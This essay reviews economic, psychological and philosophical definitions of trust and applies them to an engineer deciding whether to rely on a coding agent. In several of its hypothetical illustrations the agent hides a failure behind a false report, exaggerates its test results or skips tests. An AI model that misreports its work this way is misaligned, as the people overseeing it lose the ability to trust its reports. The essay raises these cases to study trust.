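Suppose the agent changes a help page on Monday and the payment code on Tuesday, and the engineer thinks equally well of its work on both. She merges Monday's change without reading it and reads Tuesday's line by line. By Lee and See's definition, she trusted the agent equally on both days, but the risk was higher on Tuesday.

If trust is willingness, whether she trusted the agent on both days depends on whether she has to be willing before or after she weighs the risk. *Trust Us* uses "trust" only for the decision she reaches after weighing the risk, and calls her attitude "perceived trustworthiness", so she trusted the agent on Monday but not on Tuesday. This joins the two definitions neatly, but it departs from Mayer and colleagues' model, in which the trustor already has a level of trust when she compares it with the risk. In their model,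 she could have had the same trust on both days and acted on it only on Monday.

Their definition is therefore hard to reconcile with their model. It is odd to call someone willing to be vulnerable to an agent if she refuses as soon as the vulnerability is large. A modeler can avoid the problem by putting the stakes in the threshold instead of the trust term, as Coleman did. She then needs another name, such as the decision to rely, for the result of comparing trust with the threshold.

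The choice also affects what researchers should ask. To measure attitude, they can ask the engineer how likely the agent is to do the job well, and one answer covers both days. To measure willingness, they have to ask her about each change and whether she would merge it unread.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence in an AI system

Ability applies to AI with little difficulty. An agent may be good at writing database queries and poor at laying out pages, and the engineer can learn this from its record without assuming that it wants anything.

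The concept of integrity applies in part to a coding agent. Mayer and colleagues list the match between a party's words and actions as evidence of integrity, and the engineer can compare the agent's report with the log of what it did. But they define integrity as keeping to principles, and it is disputed whether a coding agent holds principles or only behaves as if it did. Lee and See's "process" avoids the dispute because it concerns whether the system's methods suit the task. However, it does not fully replace integrity, because an agent's method of writing code may suit the task while its reports are false.

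Benevolence is harder to attribute to a machine. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, and Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, but they argue that it embodies the intentions of its designers. That may be enough for an autopilot, but it does not give the engineer benevolence as Mayer and colleagues define it. Their definition excludes the profit motive, and the company that sells the agent may want her to succeed so that she renews her subscription.

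The definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues requires only that the trustor perceive volition in the trustee, so whether it covers AI depends partly on what users believe. Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to automation more often as it took on human characteristics such as speech, and language models now converse fluently. Everett and colleagues list the belief that an AI tool is sincere as one meaning of trust. This is close to integrity, but the list does not show how many users hold that belief.

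People can also behave differently towards a machine than towards a person when both perform the same. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when participants thought a machine would take over. When they thought a person would, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to others. A person who delegates to a colleague has her own reputation to consider, but the engineer may not worry about hers when she delegates to her agent.

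A similar design could test whether users ascribe integrity to a language model. Researchers could show engineers two failures by the model that are equally hard to repair, one an honest mistake and the other hidden behind a false report. If the false report reduced trust only in the model's later reports, engineers might be treating it as a fault in one function. If it also made them suspect hidden faults in code that passes every test, they would be judging something closer to character. Whether a formal model of trust must include motives to represent that judgement is a separate question.

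### Turning the psychology into a model

A modeler can take from psychology the idea that the trustor's state of mind comes between her evidence and her action, along with a list of the factors that produce that state. Psychologists also include vulnerability in the definition of trust.

Mayer and colleagues say that trust is a function of propensity and the three perceptions, but they don't specify the function. Suppose the engineer scores an agent at 0.9 for ability, 0.9 for benevolence and 0.2 for integrity. Averaging the scores gives about 0.67, which is fairly high trust, while multiplying them gives about 0.16, which is hardly any. Multiplying fits their remark that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but averaging is a better fit for their view that a meaningful amount of trust can develop when some of the qualities are weaker.

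Psychologists also disagree about whether a single number can represent trust. Lewicki and colleagues describe some models in which distrust is the low end of a single scale, and others in which trust and distrust vary separately. The engineer may be equally confident that the agent will write good queries and that it will exaggerate its test results. On a single scale she would score somewhere in the middle, like an engineer who has never used the agent. A modeler can distinguish the two engineers by giving each task its own expectation and recording how much evidence supports it.

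## How philosophers define trust

Unlike economists and psychologists, philosophers have mostly asked how trust differs from reliance. Most hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They broadly agree that a trustor accepts some risk and relies on the trustee to be able and willing to do what she wants. They disagree about what else she must expect of the trustee, and in particular whether his reasons matter.

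Nearly all of this work concerns trust between people. Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues likes to read new code on Friday afternoons, purely out of interest, and usually spots her mistakes, so she starts saving her riskiest changes for Fridays. One week he goes home early, and a mistake reaches customers. She has no grounds for complaint, because he never said he would read anything. She would have grounds if he had agreed to read the change and then gone home. She relied on him in both cases, and she may have thought him equally likely to read the code, but most philosophers would say she trusted him only in the case where he had agreed to.

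### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance, and most later philosophical accounts start from her distinction. People who trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have to go on buying food there, but they now rely on other customers' fear of the security guards and no longer trust those customers. She also mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

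This gives a test that we can apply before any failure occurs. We ask how the trustor could fittingly react if the other person failed her. If she could fittingly feel no more than disappointment, she is only relying on him.

Many later philosophers dropped Baier's words "or at least let down" and made vulnerability to betrayal the mark of trust. Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, objects that broken trust is not always betrayal. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down, but not betrayed, when the ball goes in there. An author who misses an agreed deadline lets a journal editor down, but the editor may feel betrayed if the author sends the finished paper to a rival journal, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. Baier's later Tanner Lectures also list treason, betrayal and mere "let-down" in descending order. Her milder wording is the better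 test of trust because it covers ordinary broken agreements, such as a missed deadline.

The test detects trust but does not explain why the colleague lets the engineer down in one case and only disappoints her in the other.

### Low risk and shared interests

Some philosophers and social scientists hold that to trust someone, a person need only think the risk of relying on him is low, whatever his reasons for doing what she wants. The philosopher Karen Jones calls these "risk-assessment views". Gambetta's definition of trust as a probability is one of them.

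These views count too many people as trusting. Baier points out that blackmailers also depend on the reactions of others. A blackmailer may be 95% sure that his victim will pay, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her, and odder for him to feel let down if she went to the police. Paul Faulkner responds by accepting two kinds of trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes. In predictive trust, the trustor relies on another person and believes that this person will perform, and is only disappointed if they don't. In affective trust, the trustor also thinks that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. An economist who wants to explain why a bank lends money may need only predictive trust, but she then has to accept that the blackmailer trusts his victim in this sense.

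Russell Hardin tried to distinguish trust from reliance while still explaining trust through self-interest. In his account, a trustworthy person wants to continue his relationship with the trustor and therefore counts her interests among his own. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. The account suits people who know little about each other beyond their interests. The shipowner in Coleman's example would be trustworthy in this sense if he looked after Hambros's interests because he hoped to borrow from the bank again.

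The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample to Hardin's definition is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. They have an interest in not being objectified, but as long as they don't know what he is thinking, he can ignore it and serve enough of their other interests to keep them. He counts as trustworthy under Hardin's definition, but the women would disagree if they knew his reasons.

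A defender of Hardin could reply that the employer is trustworthy about pay and hours, and that his motive would alarm the women because it implies he might dismiss someone once he stopped finding her attractive. To test this reply, suppose it were certain that he would treat all of them well until they retired. Anyone who still refuses to call him trustworthy thinks that motives matter in themselves, not only as evidence of what a person will do.

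### Goodwill

Baier thought the extra element was goodwill. A person who trusts someone depends on that person's goodwill towards her, and so is vulnerable to its limits. When the colleague forgets his promise and goes home, he lets the engineer down because he has shown too little concern for her.

Jones developed this idea in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), describing trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. She thought of this optimism as a feeling that need not include a belief. The feeling limits the conclusions a trustor will draw. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a suspicious person assumes that a friend is late because the friend has no regard for her feelings, while someone who trusts the friend does not jump to that conclusion.

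We also seem to trust people whose goodwill we have no reason to assume. Baier herself mentions travellers who ask strangers for directions, passengers who fall asleep on trains, and soldiers who trust the enemy not to fire on a white flag, though she allows that the goodwill might be minimal. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites an example from Onora O'Neill that is harder to accommodate, since a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism and expect no goodwill at all. Jones at first interpreted goodwill broadly enough to include conscientiousness, but abandoned the account after deciding that this made goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

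A person can also depend on someone's goodwill without trusting her. Richard Holton's example is a confidence trickster who relies on his victim's kindness to get her money. Jones added the condition that a trustor expects the other person to be moved by the thought that she is counting on him. But a trickster who invents a sick child expects his victim to be moved by just that thought. Zac Cogley (2012) later added a different condition, that the trustor believes the other person *owes* her goodwill. This does more to exclude the trickster, because he does not believe his victim owes him goodwill.

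Cogley's revision does not resolve O'Neill's example of the doctor. It also raises a doubt about goodwill, because if the trustor believes that the other person owes her something, it is unclear why that has to be goodwill. The colleague owed the engineer a careful reading of her code, and she could have trusted him to provide it whether or not he liked her.

### Responsibility and commitment

In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Holton argued that the extra element is the participant stance that the trustor takes towards the trustee. She treats him as a person responsible for his actions, not as an object whose behaviour she predicts. She is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her and grateful if he does not. Holton's trickster is not ready to feel either, and if his victim keeps her money, he can look for another victim.

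Hawley objected that people take this stance in many dealings that have nothing to do with trust. Her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night and would naturally treat her as a responsible person. But if he knows she does not want dinner to be a matter of trust between them, he has no reason to feel betrayed when she does not cook.

Margaret Urban Walker's version of the theory can handle this case because it distinguishes two kinds of expectation. A predictive expectation is a belief that someone will do something, while a normative expectation is a demand that he do it because he should. The partner's expectation of dinner is only predictive, as was the engineer's expectation of the colleague's Friday reading until the colleague agreed to do it. Walker does not require any particular motive. A trustworthy person may act from goodwill, pride in his role or fear of a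 penalty, so O'Neill's doctor is not a problem for her theory.

*Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (Hawley, 2014) explains when a normative expectation is appropriate. Hawley proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to meet that commitment. Distrusting him means believing that he has the commitment but not relying on him to meet it. A commitment may come from a promise, a role or a custom, and a person may have one without wanting it. If someone always brings too much lunch to work, a colleague who eats the leftovers merely relies on him. But if he has agreed to bring lunch for them both tomorrow, she can trust him to bring it.

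Hawley also imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert, where nobody has undertaken to respect anyone's life. Each may predict whether the other will shoot, but neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Baier's soldiers are in a different position, presumably because a white flag invokes a rule that both armies recognise.

Tallant, in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, found a gap in these definitions. Alice promises to water Ethel's plants while Ethel is away. Ethel then accepts the same offer from Alistair, because he has been having a hard time and needs a reason to leave the house. Ethel believes that Alice has made a commitment, but she does not rely on Alice to meet it. By Hawley's definition, Ethel therefore distrusts Alice, which is plainly wrong. Tallant proposes that distrust requires reservations about whether the other person can be relied on, and that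 we can trust someone we do not need to rely on if we believe that we could rely on them.

Andrew Kirton's counterexample is more damaging. A sailor whose ship had sunk was struggling in the water while the officers sat in relatively safe lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they kept it. A defender of Hawley could say that the rescuers had a second commitment, to help whoever was in most danger. But if we can find a commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, "commitment" becomes as much a catchall as "goodwill" did.

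### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

For Nguyen, to trust someone or something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This account drops the assumption that a trustor must believe something about the other person's motives or commitments. The trustor is disposed both to accept immediately that the job will get done and to turn aside doubts about this. Strong enough evidence can still overcome both dispositions.

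One of his examples is his own car accident, in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards, his opinion of the average driver was unchanged and he still had to rely on other drivers, but he could no longer drive without worrying about them. If he is right about his own beliefs, his trust fell while his estimate of the risk stayed the same, which would be impossible if trust were a probability.

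Nguyen's account also covers trust in objects. A novice climber may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry about hers halfway up the wall. She relies on the rope but does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor until falling bores them. By then they trust the rope and can give their full attention to the climb.

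One objection is that a rope cannot betray anyone. Nguyen replies that people do speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own failing memory. He thinks we feel betrayed when something we had made part of our thinking or movement stops working as a part of us. A collapsing shelf is annoying, but we react more sharply when a car's steering fails. Yet we may be furious with a distant official who mishandles a visa application without feeling betrayed by him, even though he had a commitment to us.

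This explains the feeling better than it justifies a complaint. The driver whose steering fails has nobody to blame unless a person built or serviced the car badly, whereas the engineer can blame her colleague. Nguyen accepts this difference. He does not think objects deserve moral criticism, and he offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside those that other philosophers describe. Some philosophers go further, including Tallant, who argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* that people really do trust inanimate objects, against what he takes to be the orthodox view. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, rejects the definition of trust as reliance plus something more. She treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form justified beliefs.

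### Trusting without believing

On the simplest belief-based accounts, trusting someone to do something requires believing that they will do it. One argument for this condition is that it separates trust from wishful thinking. For example, someone who lends £100 to a relative who has never repaid a debt may hope to get the money back without trusting the relative to repay it.

The standard counterexample is therapeutic trust, as in Victoria McGeer's case of the parents who lend a teenager the car to make him more responsible. Suppose they think he will take care of the car with probability 0.4, and they gain 2 if he does and lose 3 if he does not. The expected value of lending it for the evening is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1. If lending it also makes him more responsible, which they value at 4 whatever happens to the car, the total is 3. Lending the car is then worthwhile even though their trust,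 in Gambetta's sense, is low.

Stout distinguishes trusting behaviour from the attitude of trust, which he regards as a disposition to behave in that way across a range of situations. He concludes that the parents behave trustingly on this occasion but have an attitude of distrust. In the same way, soldiers with no other option may surrender to an enemy they expect to shoot them.

A theory based on normative expectations can instead count the parents as trusting, because they hold the teenager to a standard that they doubt he will meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he would be more likely to disappoint them than to betray them. But a person can foresee a betrayal and still suffer it, as Stout says of Jesus and Judas, so the parents' low expectations do not rule out betrayal.

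Holton gives the example of a trust fall, an exercise popular with drama groups in which a person lets herself fall backwards into the arms of the others. She does not know whether they will catch her, but Holton thinks that she can decide to trust them without first believing that they will. Baier doubted that people can trust at will. When someone says "Trust me!", she wrote, either we already do or we need a reason to. Pamela Hieronymi says that the person who falls merely entrusts herself to the group, which means acting as if she trusted them. Nguyen agrees, and adds that groups use the exercise because their members do not trust each other yet.

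Both cases are easier to describe if we separate the decision to rely from the state of mind behind it. The parents decide to rely on the teenager even though their expectation is low, and the person who falls decides to rely while their expectation is still unsettled. A modeler who reserves "trust" for the expectation can represent both decisions, but some philosophers would call the decisions themselves trust.

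### Trusting someone to do something

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. The two versions can lead to different verdicts. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. If the parents trusted him to mind the child, and he did so, then on the first version he did what he was trusted to do. On Baier's version he acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because the parents left only the child in his care and he took charge of the room as well.

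Baier's version also allows the trusted person some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to do something sensible if the postbox is sealed, such as bringing the letter home. The parent could not list every such surprise in advance, so a modeler who defines X as a fixed series of actions would count bringing the letter home as a failure, even though it is what the parent would want.

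Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without having a task in mind, so the basic relation must be that A trusts B. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would explain as loving someone *for* a particular thing. Hawley tries to derive the general relation from the specific one by defining trust in a person as relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. This works for adults but not for infants, who have no concept of commitment. The objection matters less for a model of decisions, since an adult deciding whether to rely on someone usually has a task in mind. Some philosophers name a domain instead of a task. The relation may also need a separate place for the conditions in which B acts.

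### Is a prediction enough?

Philosophers provide hard cases for testing a formal model of trust. Suppose a modeler assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of three events: Kant takes his usual walk, the blackmailer's victim pays, and the colleague reads the code as he promised. Trust is equally high in all three cases under Gambetta's definition. If the gains and losses are also the same, Coleman's condition yields the same decision in each case, which is correct when the only question is whether to rely on the event. A neighbour who wants to know when to leave the house needs only the probability that Kant will be on time.

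The three cases differ in what happens after a failure, and a model based on predictions can explain part of the difference. When the colleague breaks his promise, the engineer learns something about his other promises, but when he skips a Friday's reading that he never promised, she learns only that his hobby is irregular. She should therefore lower more of her estimates after the broken promise.

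But suppose he apologises and the engineer comes to believe that he is just as likely to read her next change as he was before, yet she still refuses to depend on him. Her estimate, her gain and the cost of repairs are the same as when she last relied on him, so they cannot explain her refusal. To explain it, the modeler would have to add a normative expectation to the model or count being let down again as part of what she stands to lose.

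## Finding what the definitions share

Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether trust is a probability, a willingness or a special kind of reliance. A modeler who wants to draw on all three fields needs to know what their definitions have in common, if anything. Researchers have looked for a common core by sorting definitions into types, counting the terms in them, and deriving a new definition from the assumptions that earlier authors shared.

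### Sorting the meanings

Part of the disagreement arises because the word "trust" has many meanings. In *What is Trust?*, McKnight and Chervany (2000) report that three unabridged dictionaries had an average of 17 definitions for "trust", compared with an average of 4.7 for "cooperation", "confidence" and "predictable".

They also classified the definitions in 65 articles and books from psychology, management and other social sciences. These works largely agree on what makes someone worth trusting. Of their 98 mentions of a trustee's qualities, 38 concern benevolence, 26 integrity, 20 competence and 6 predictability, leaving 8 for everything else. This agreement is less useful for AI than for people, because benevolence, the quality mentioned most often, is also the hardest to attribute to a coding agent. The qualities that matter also vary with the situation. In their 1996 review, McKnight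 and Chervany describe a patient who wants a correct diagnosis and does not mind whether her doctor is kind or only wants the fee. His motives will matter to her if he has to choose between two treatments and one earns him more.

The works agree much less about what kind of thing trust is, so McKnight and Chervany kept several concepts and linked them. In their 2000 version, an engineer has a *disposition to trust* if she tends to depend on new tools until one fails. She has *institution-based trust* if she thinks that backups and company rules will keep a release from going badly wrong. Her *trusting beliefs* are about qualities of the agent itself, such as its competence, and her *trusting intention* is her willingness to depend on it. The 1996 version also included trusting behaviour, which McKnight and Chervany later dropped because researchers already had other names for what it covered,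 such as cooperation and risk-taking.

Researchers can use this typology to report which kind of trust they have studied, but it leaves a modeler with four quantities instead of one.

### Counting the terms

In *Trust Variety* (2003), the marketing scholar Sandro Castaldo compared the wording of 72 definitions and found that 34 of them called trust an expectation or a belief. However, disciplines differed on what the trustor expects. For example, psychologists emphasised goodwill and consistent behaviour, while management researchers emphasised the trustee's abilities and results.

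Castaldo, Katia Premazzi and Fabrizio Zerbini followed this in 2010 with a computer-aided content analysis, *The Meaning(s) of Trust*. They collected definitions published over 20 years in the most influential marketing, strategy and organisation journals. As described by Pasquini, in *A Rubik's Cube Called Trust*, they listed how often each term appeared and mapped which terms appeared together, then grouped the terms into five recurring building blocks:

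- the subjects, meaning the trustor and the trustee with their qualities
- the nature of trust, usually a willingness, an expectation or an attitude
- the actions that the trust is about
- the consequences, which are usually favourable to the trustor
- the context, which is usually uncertain.

Definitions tended to specify who trusts whom (the subjects) and what state of mind that involves (the nature of trust), which was the most common combination of elements. They were less consistent about the other elements.

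The three researchers also traced which papers cited which, and found that only two were both heavily cited and closely connected to the others. One defined trust as a willingness to rely on someone, the other as confidence. Counts of terms can therefore overstate agreement. If twenty authors borrow a definition from the same well-known paper, the count records twenty agreements, although nineteen of them may have thought little about it. McKnight and Chervany avoided this problem by leaving out works with borrowed definitions. But they also included works because their definitions were unusual, so their sample probably exaggerates the disagreement.

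Castaldo and his co-authors studied business relationships, and McKnight and Chervany did not include philosophy among their groups of disciplines, so neither result is good evidence of what philosophers would accept.

In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) adapted the building blocks for research on teams of people and AI systems. They checked seven well-known definitions for five features. By their coding, all seven include an expectation and a positive outcome for the trustor, six include a specific trustee, five include risk or vulnerability, and three include future actions.

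Such coding requires judgement. Rotter defines trust as an expectation that one can rely on what others say or promise. McGrath and colleagues find no future action in this definition, although keeping a promise is surely an action. They also find an expectation in Lee and See's definition, although Lee and See called trust an attitude partly to distinguish it from belief.

### Deriving a definition

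Bauer defines trust as the trustor's estimate of how likely the trustee is to do what she prefers. He builds this definition from a trustor A, a trustee B and some behaviour X. Gambetta, Dasgupta, Coleman and the sociologist Claus Offe all connect trust with a belief about how likely X is, so Bauer represents that belief as a number from 0 to 1. The belief is normally about the future, since most authors agree that trust concerns what someone will do. A must also prefer that B does X, because otherwise her belief would be a simple expectation. Bauer does not restrict what A, B and X can be, so B can be a neighbour who should return a loan or a car that should not break down.

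Bauer deliberately refers to what the trustor prefers instead of what is in her interest. If a friend lies to us for our own good, the lie may serve our interest, but we still feel betrayed because we would have preferred the truth.

The derivation is clear, but it does not show that everyone shares its assumptions. The step to probabilities relies on authors who think of trust much as economists do. Bauer cites Baier for the idea that trust relates a trustor, a trustee and something entrusted, but Baier's example of a blackmailer who is sure he will be paid counts against Bauer's final definition.

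### Four shared features

Rajeev Bhattacharya, Timothy Devinney and Madan Pillutla gave the most compact statement of what the definitions share, and also expressed it mathematically, in *A Formal Model of Trust Based on Outcomes* (1998). Their verbal definition, which Kearns quotes, describes trust as an expectancy of positive or nonnegative outcomes, based on the "expected action of another party" in an uncertain interaction.

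This definition has four features: an expectation, an outcome that matters to the trustor, another party's action, and uncertainty. The engineer expects the coding agent's change to work. She will save an afternoon if it does and may lose a weekend if it does not. The result depends on the agent's work, and she does not know whether that work was done well. The word "nonnegative" covers cases in which the best outcome is that nothing happens. If she trusts the agent to leave the customer database alone, she gains nothing when it does but avoids a loss.

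Bauer's definition is similar, except that his trustor has a preference about what the trustee does, while Bhattacharya and colleagues' trustor cares about the result. For example, the agent may write a sound change that fails because a server breaks down. The agent then did what the engineer preferred, but the outcome was still bad for her.

Bigley and Pearce (1998), in *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science*, found that vulnerability was the one theme running through research on trust. It is not on the list, but the listed features already account for it. If the outcome matters to the engineer, depends on the agent and could be bad, she risks a loss as soon as she relies on the agent.

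The table below shows which of the four features each of nine definitions includes. "Implied" means that the definition does not mention the feature but would make little sense without it. Gambetta and Coleman were sociologists, but the table lists them under economics because their definitions belong to that tradition.

How the table classifies a definition can depend on its wording. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) attributes two definitions to Gambetta. In one, the trustee's action affects what the trustor does, and in the other, the trustor's welfare depends on that action. The table uses the first, so it marks the outcome as implied.

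The only new definition in the table comes from the psychologist Morton Deutsch. In 1958 he wrote that a person trusts in the occurrence of an event if she expects it and acts on that expectation, even though she would lose more if she were wrong than she would gain if she were right. In Coleman's terms, L is greater than G, so the threshold L/(G + L) is always above one half. By this definition, an engineer who merges a change to the help pages unread does not trust the agent, because she would save two hours if she were right and lose only half an hour if she were wrong.

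| Definition | Expectation | Outcome | Another's action | Uncertainty | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambetta (economics) | stated | implied | stated | stated | The trustor forms her belief before she can monitor the action, or regardless of whether she can |
| Coleman (economics) | implied | stated | stated | stated | She gives the trustee control of resources |
| Deutsch (psychology) | stated | stated | absent | implied | She could lose more than she could gain |
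| Mayer and colleagues (psychology) | stated | stated | stated | implied | She is willing to be vulnerable |
| Lee and See (psychology) | implied | stated | stated | stated | Trust is an attitude, which includes feeling |
| Baier (philosophy) | implied | stated | implied | implied | She depends on the trustee's goodwill |
| Holton (philosophy) | absent | implied | stated | implied | She is ready to feel betrayed or grateful |
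| Hawley (philosophy) | implied | implied | stated | absent | She believes that the trustee has a commitment |
| Nguyen (philosophy) | implied | implied | implied | absent | She is disposed to turn aside doubts |

None of the nine definitions explicitly includes all four features, and the outcome is the only feature that is explicit or implied in all nine. The definitions from economics and psychology fit these features better than those from philosophy, which is unsurprising because Bhattacharya and colleagues set out to combine ideas from the first two fields.

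### Removing one feature at a time

Another way to test the four features is to remove each in turn and ask whether what remains is still trust.

Without uncertainty, the engineer has knowledge. If she reads the agent's change and a proof checker confirms that it does exactly what she asked for, she no longer needs to trust the agent about that change. Kearns points out that computer security specialists treat verification as a substitute for trust. A "zero trust" network gives each device minimal permissions until it has passed strong checks, and the motto of such networks is "never trust, always verify". The inventor of Bitcoin likewise presented it as a way to make payments without relying on trust. But checks depend on assumptions. Bitcoin's checks prevent fraud only as long as dishonest participants are a minority in the network, so its users have to count on the majority instead of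 trusting a bank.

The uncertainty that trust requires is better understood as the possibility that the trustee will fail, which can exist even when the trustor feels certain. This is in line with Bauer's reply about complete certainty. The crew of the Royal Majesty may have felt certain about their navigation system, but it would be strange to conclude from this that they did not trust it.

If the outcome does not matter to the engineer, she is only making a prediction. She may be 95% sure that the agent will put its comments above the code instead of beside it, but if she doesn't care where they go, she is not trusting it to put them there. She also has to want the outcome. If she is just as sure that the agent will skip the slow tests, and she wants them run, she has a reason to check its work.

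If the outcome does not depend on another party's action, the trustor is betting on nature. Suppose she releases her own code on a night when a storm might cut the power to the data centre. She expects the power to stay on but cannot be sure, and a cut would harm her. Deutsch's definition could count this as trust, but most people would probably call it a gamble. Whether a coding agent acts in the sense that a colleague does is debatable. A modeler can avoid that debate by following Lee and See, who count anything that acts on the trustor's behalf as an agent, which includes a coding agent but not a storm.

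Expectation is less clearly necessary than the other three features. An engineer who thinks a change will probably fail, but merges it because the release is tonight, is relying on the agent without trusting it. On some accounts, though, similar cases would still count as trust. QUT's *Definitions of Trust*, from a university course, quotes a 1967 definition of trust as reliance on a person's behaviour to achieve a desired but uncertain objective in a risky situation. This definition includes the other three features but not what the trustor expects. Holton's trust fall is also described as trust without this expectation.

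### How deep the agreement goes

The same word can mean different things in different definitions. Some of the definitions Castaldo reviewed concern an expectation that someone will behave predictably, and others an expectation that they will behave in an ethically correct way. These are close to Walker's predictive and normative expectations. Suppose an engineer has instructed the agent to run every test. She thinks there is only an even chance that it will, but she will complain to the vendor if it does not. Her colleague thinks it 90% likely that the agent will run the tests, but he never asked for them and would not complain if it didn't. Both could say "I expect it to run the tests", and a count of terms would treat the two statements as agreement.

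Bigley and Pearce found the same problem with vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, while the sociologist Susan Shapiro equated it with actually being vulnerable, as people are whenever an agent acts for them. Lynne Zucker, also a sociologist, defined trust as shared expectations that people take for granted, so they notice their vulnerability only after someone has harmed them.

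Bigley and Pearce therefore doubted that a universal definition would be useful. A definition that covered all the variety in the literature would be too complicated to work with, and one that left it out would be too abstract for researchers to know what data to collect. They suggested asking "Which trust and when?" instead of "What is trust?" and grouping studies by the problem they address, such as how strangers deal with each other or how people deal with those they know. On this view, an engineer's first week with an agent and her two-hundredth change may call for different concepts of trust. This is a good argument against looking for a definition that fits every study, but not against a model of one engineer and one agent, which is already limited to a particular problem.

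*Perspectives on Trust* (2025) contrasts social science theories that explain trust by people's personalities or reasoning with those that treat it as a property of communities, institutions or whole societies. The first feature fits the latter badly, because a society does not have expectations in the way that an engineer does.

Philosophers object more directly. In Hawley's example, a woman who eats a colleague's leftover lunch expects there to be food, will go hungry if there is none, depends on what he does, and cannot be sure what he will do. All four features are present, but for Hawley this is only reliance. Some philosophers have used this example to argue that leading definitions in business research, including Mayer and colleagues', do not distinguish trust from reliance.

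Similarly, suppose the agent has always updated the documentation without being asked when it changed the code, and the engineer has stopped updating it herself. The four features imply that she trusts the agent to update the documentation. By Hawley's definition, she only relies on the agent, because it never undertook to do this.

The four features are therefore not sufficient for trust as most philosophers understand it. They are also not necessary for everything people call trust, since they leave out therapeutic trust and, as Kearns adds, infants' trust in their caregivers.

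The four features are more defensible as requirements for a model of the engineer's decision. If the outcome did not matter to her, did not depend on the agent, or could not be bad, she would have no decision about trust to make. Including the expectation is a choice, since Holton and others use "trust" without it. The reason to require it is that the model could not otherwise distinguish an engineer who merges a change because she thinks it will work from one who merges it because she has run out of time. Whether the four features are enough for trust in a coding agent depends on whether goodwill and commitment, which philosophers add to the requirements for trusting people, make sense for a machine.

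## Stating who is trusted, with what, and under which conditions

The four shared features do not specify whom the trustor trusts, with what, or under which conditions. The question "Do you trust AI?" doesn't specify these either. An engineer might take "AI" to mean her coding agent, chatbots in general, or the companies that sell them. She might give her agent 0.9 for correcting a help page and 0.3 for redesigning a database. If she answers with a single number, nobody can tell which cases it covers, so it cannot serve as p in Coleman's condition.

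### The trustee

Even "my coding agent" can refer to several things. It can mean the model, the trained system that generates the code, or the product a software company has built around it, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. The product may run several agents, with one writing the code and another reviewing it. The engineer may also mean the company that sells the product.

Each of these can deserve a different expectation. The same model may write better code in a product that lets it run tests than in one that does not. Suppose 80% of the writing agent's changes work, and the reviewing agent finds and repairs 60% of the faulty ones. Then 92% of the team's changes work. If the stakes are high enough that the engineer needs a 90% chance that a change works, she should rely on the team but not on the writing agent alone.

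Research on trust in AI does not always separate the system from its maker. Annotators for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, judged whether a post expressed trust or distrust in "generative AI models or companies". On that question, a post that praises the code ChatGPT writes but attacks how OpenAI handles data gets the same label as a post with mixed feelings about the code.

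People seem to trust AI systems and the companies that make them to different degrees. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed roughly 1,000 people about both in each of three rounds in 2025. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that they trusted AI chatbots but not the companies that make them. American surveys have found similar distrust of tech and AI leaders. In the Pew Research Center's November survey, 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). In a poll of 1,088 people, a majority distrusted each of nine AI leaders, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*).

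However, the Collective Intelligence Project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right. Both the trustee and the task changed, so some of the gap may come from the task. A company can give its customers a helpful chatbot and still do wrong by its employees or by the writers whose books it used. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because it asked Americans about a single task, using AI responsibly. The share who said a party could be trusted to do this, minus the share who said it could not, was −14 points for AI companies, −6 for respondents' own employers and +16 for respondents themselves.

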